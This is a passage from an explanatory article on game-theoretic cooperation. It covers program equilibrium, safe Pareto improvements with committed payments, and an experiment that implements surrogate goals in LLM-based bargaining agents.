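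The simplest way to check the other side's instructions is to test whether the two programs are identical, but programs from separate developers rarely are. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that can cooperate with programs that differ from it. It cooperates with probability 1 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs always cooperate, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating anything further. Oesterheld said on the AXRP podcast that credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI than for people, because developers can give an AI system any goals and change its source code.

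Not every game allows this kind of improvement, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game does is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, create more opportunities for such improvements by letting players commit to payments. In their example, Ann and Bob each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Bob can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and him 0, but swerving is always better for him.

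The two announce "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting directly, and commit to a result for each pair of announcements. If Ann announces "dare" and Bob "swerve", she dares, he concedes and she pays him 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both announce "dare", a random draw decides whether both dare or both swerve, with odds set so that each gets −2 on average. With similar commitments for the other two pairs, every original payoff x becomes 0.5x + 2.5. This is never lower than x, because without conceding, no payoff in the original game is above 5. The new game also has the same strategic structure, so both players should prefer it, even if each expects the other to swerve. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger.

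An outsider who chooses the rules can use the same reasoning. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) proposes using it to compare mechanisms that have several equilibria, without first deciding which equilibrium the agents would play.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried one kind of safe Pareto improvement with AI agents. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent leaves a market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal of caring as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses and she carries out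 the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching surrogate threat to burn money, and measured how often models gave in to each. They compared four methods. The first was to explain the surrogate goal in the prompt, and the second was to fine-tune the model on suitable responses. The third used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation. The fourth did the same with a model fine-tuned for translating.

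Fine-tuning and the three-step method were about equally good at making the model respond the same way to both kinds of threat, and both did far better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt sometimes had strong undesirable effects on behaviour in other situations.

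In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. The fine-tuning experiments used only GPT-3.5, an old model. More importantly, the agents responded to written scenarios, not to another agent that chose its threats. Alice has a reason to switch to burning money only if she believes Bob's agent really cares about it, and the experiment did not test whether a threatening agent would believe this.

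The studies of the other methods did not involve AI agents. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested their mechanism on people, as did Chen, Holden and colleagues. In their tests, Sauerberg and Oesterheld only computed which improvements exist in random games. The results on small fines and possibilistic beliefs are theorems. The two-stage mechanism would be a natural one to test on AI agents next, because its guarantee needs only three rounds of elimination. Researchers could let models from different developers trade under it, and vary what they tell each model about the other's competence.
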